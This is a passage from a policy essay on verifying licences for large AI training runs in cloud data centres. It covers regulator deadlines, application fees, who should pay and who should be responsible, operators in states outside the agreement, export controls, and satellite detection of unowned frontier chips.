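The strict rule would also let regulators obstruct a company by not answering. If the regulator that issued the licence missed the four-hour deadline, the operator's own regulator should therefore decide. If the operator could reach neither regulator, the run would have to wait. The help desk could also end up approving everything, so it should publish how many licences that failed the check it lets through, and why.

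### Who should pay and who should be responsible

Operators should get the certificates free, since a fee would give them an excuse not to collect them. ICAO already distributes a list of certificates for verifying health documents without charge, as a "Global Public Good", using equipment from a Luxembourg state agency.

Developers could cover the directory's cost through a fee on each licence application. At 2026 rates, the passport directory's 107 participants would pay about $2 million a year in total. A directory for AI licences would be smaller, but even if it cost as much and regulators received only ten applications a year, the fee would be $200,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the price of Northlight's booking. The fee should be the same whether or not the regulator grants the licence, so that regulators do not earn more by approving more runs.

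Governments should pay for the inspections and test licences, because an operator that paid for its own tests would have some influence over how many there were.

Responsibility matters at least as much as money. American officials tested software for full passport checks years before they used it, but no office would take charge of the certificate database. Each AI regulator should therefore name one office to keep its certificates up to date and answer operators' questions. Each operator should name a senior person who has the authority to refuse a booking and whose pay does not depend on sales. The inspectors should work separately from the officials who grant licences, because those officials may not want to discover that a developer they approved has broken the rules.

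### Operators outside the agreement

None of these measures applies to an operator in a state that has not joined the agreement. Such an operator could rent chips to anyone, and it might gain customers because of strict checks elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that if one country acts alone, risky projects may move to places with less scrutiny.

Participating states could still forbid their own companies to train AI models without a licence, even abroad. That would restrain a developer with offices and staff in a participating state, but not one based entirely in countries outside the agreement.

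Controlling the supply of chips offers more influence. *Governing Through the Cloud* discusses making access to advanced chips depend on joining the scheme, which is possible only while the United States and its allies control chip manufacture. It also acknowledges that refusing to sell chips could hurt the American chip industry. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, and only one would restrict cloud access for those outside the agreement.

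Export controls don't remove chips that a country already has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Even 200,000 of these chips would be enough for ten runs the size of Northlight's at once.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, so they would probably detect a single site with 20,000 chips. The images would not show what the chips were doing. A site with 1,000 chips would use about 1 megawatt and could look like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, if dangerous systems need less computing power in future, the search for hidden chips will fail before any other part of an agreement.
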